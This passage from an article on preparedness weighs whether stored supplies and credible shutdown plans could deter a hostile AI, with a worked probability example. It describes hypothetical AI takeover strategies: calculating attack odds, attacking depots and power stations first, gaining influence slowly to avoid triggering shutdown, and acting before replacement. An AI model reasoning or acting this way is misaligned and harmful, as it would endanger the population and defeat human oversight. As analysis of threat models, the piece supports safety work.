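These measures help most when the disruption is short or when undamaged regions can send aid. Jurkovic's two weeks of supplies would last through many blackouts, but would not cover what he fears most, which is humanity being destroyed or disempowered. He thinks the chance of that happening by the end of 2030 is about 50% unless people deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI.

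### Whether resilience would deter a hostile AI

Gruetzemacher suggests that preparation might deter a hostile AI system, but this depends on the system believing that people would use their emergency measures. It has less reason to believe they would go through with a shutdown if that would kill a large part of the population, so stores of food and medicine make the threat more credible.

Suppose a hostile system estimates that a shutdown would defeat it 80% of the time, and that leaders have a 20% chance of ordering one in time. It would then put its attempt's chance of success at 84%. If better preparation raised the estimated chance of a timely order to 70%, that figure would fall to 44%. A system that saw a 60% chance of achieving its goals by cooperating would then do better to cooperate, though it might still make the attempt if it expected its developers to replace it soon.

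Deterrence also requires the system to know about the preparations. Publishing detailed plans would show it which depots and power stations to attack first, but secret plans might not deter it. A system deterred from an open attack might instead gain influence slowly, without causing an emergency that would prompt people to use their plans. Nobody has tested any of this against a hostile AI system.

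Stored supplies matter while people can still shut down an AI system's power and computers and have to survive the consequences. They can do little once people have permanently lost control. Four and a half months of fuel is a long time for engineers repairing a grid, but an AI system that controlled the world's factories could wait for the fuel to run out or take the depots.
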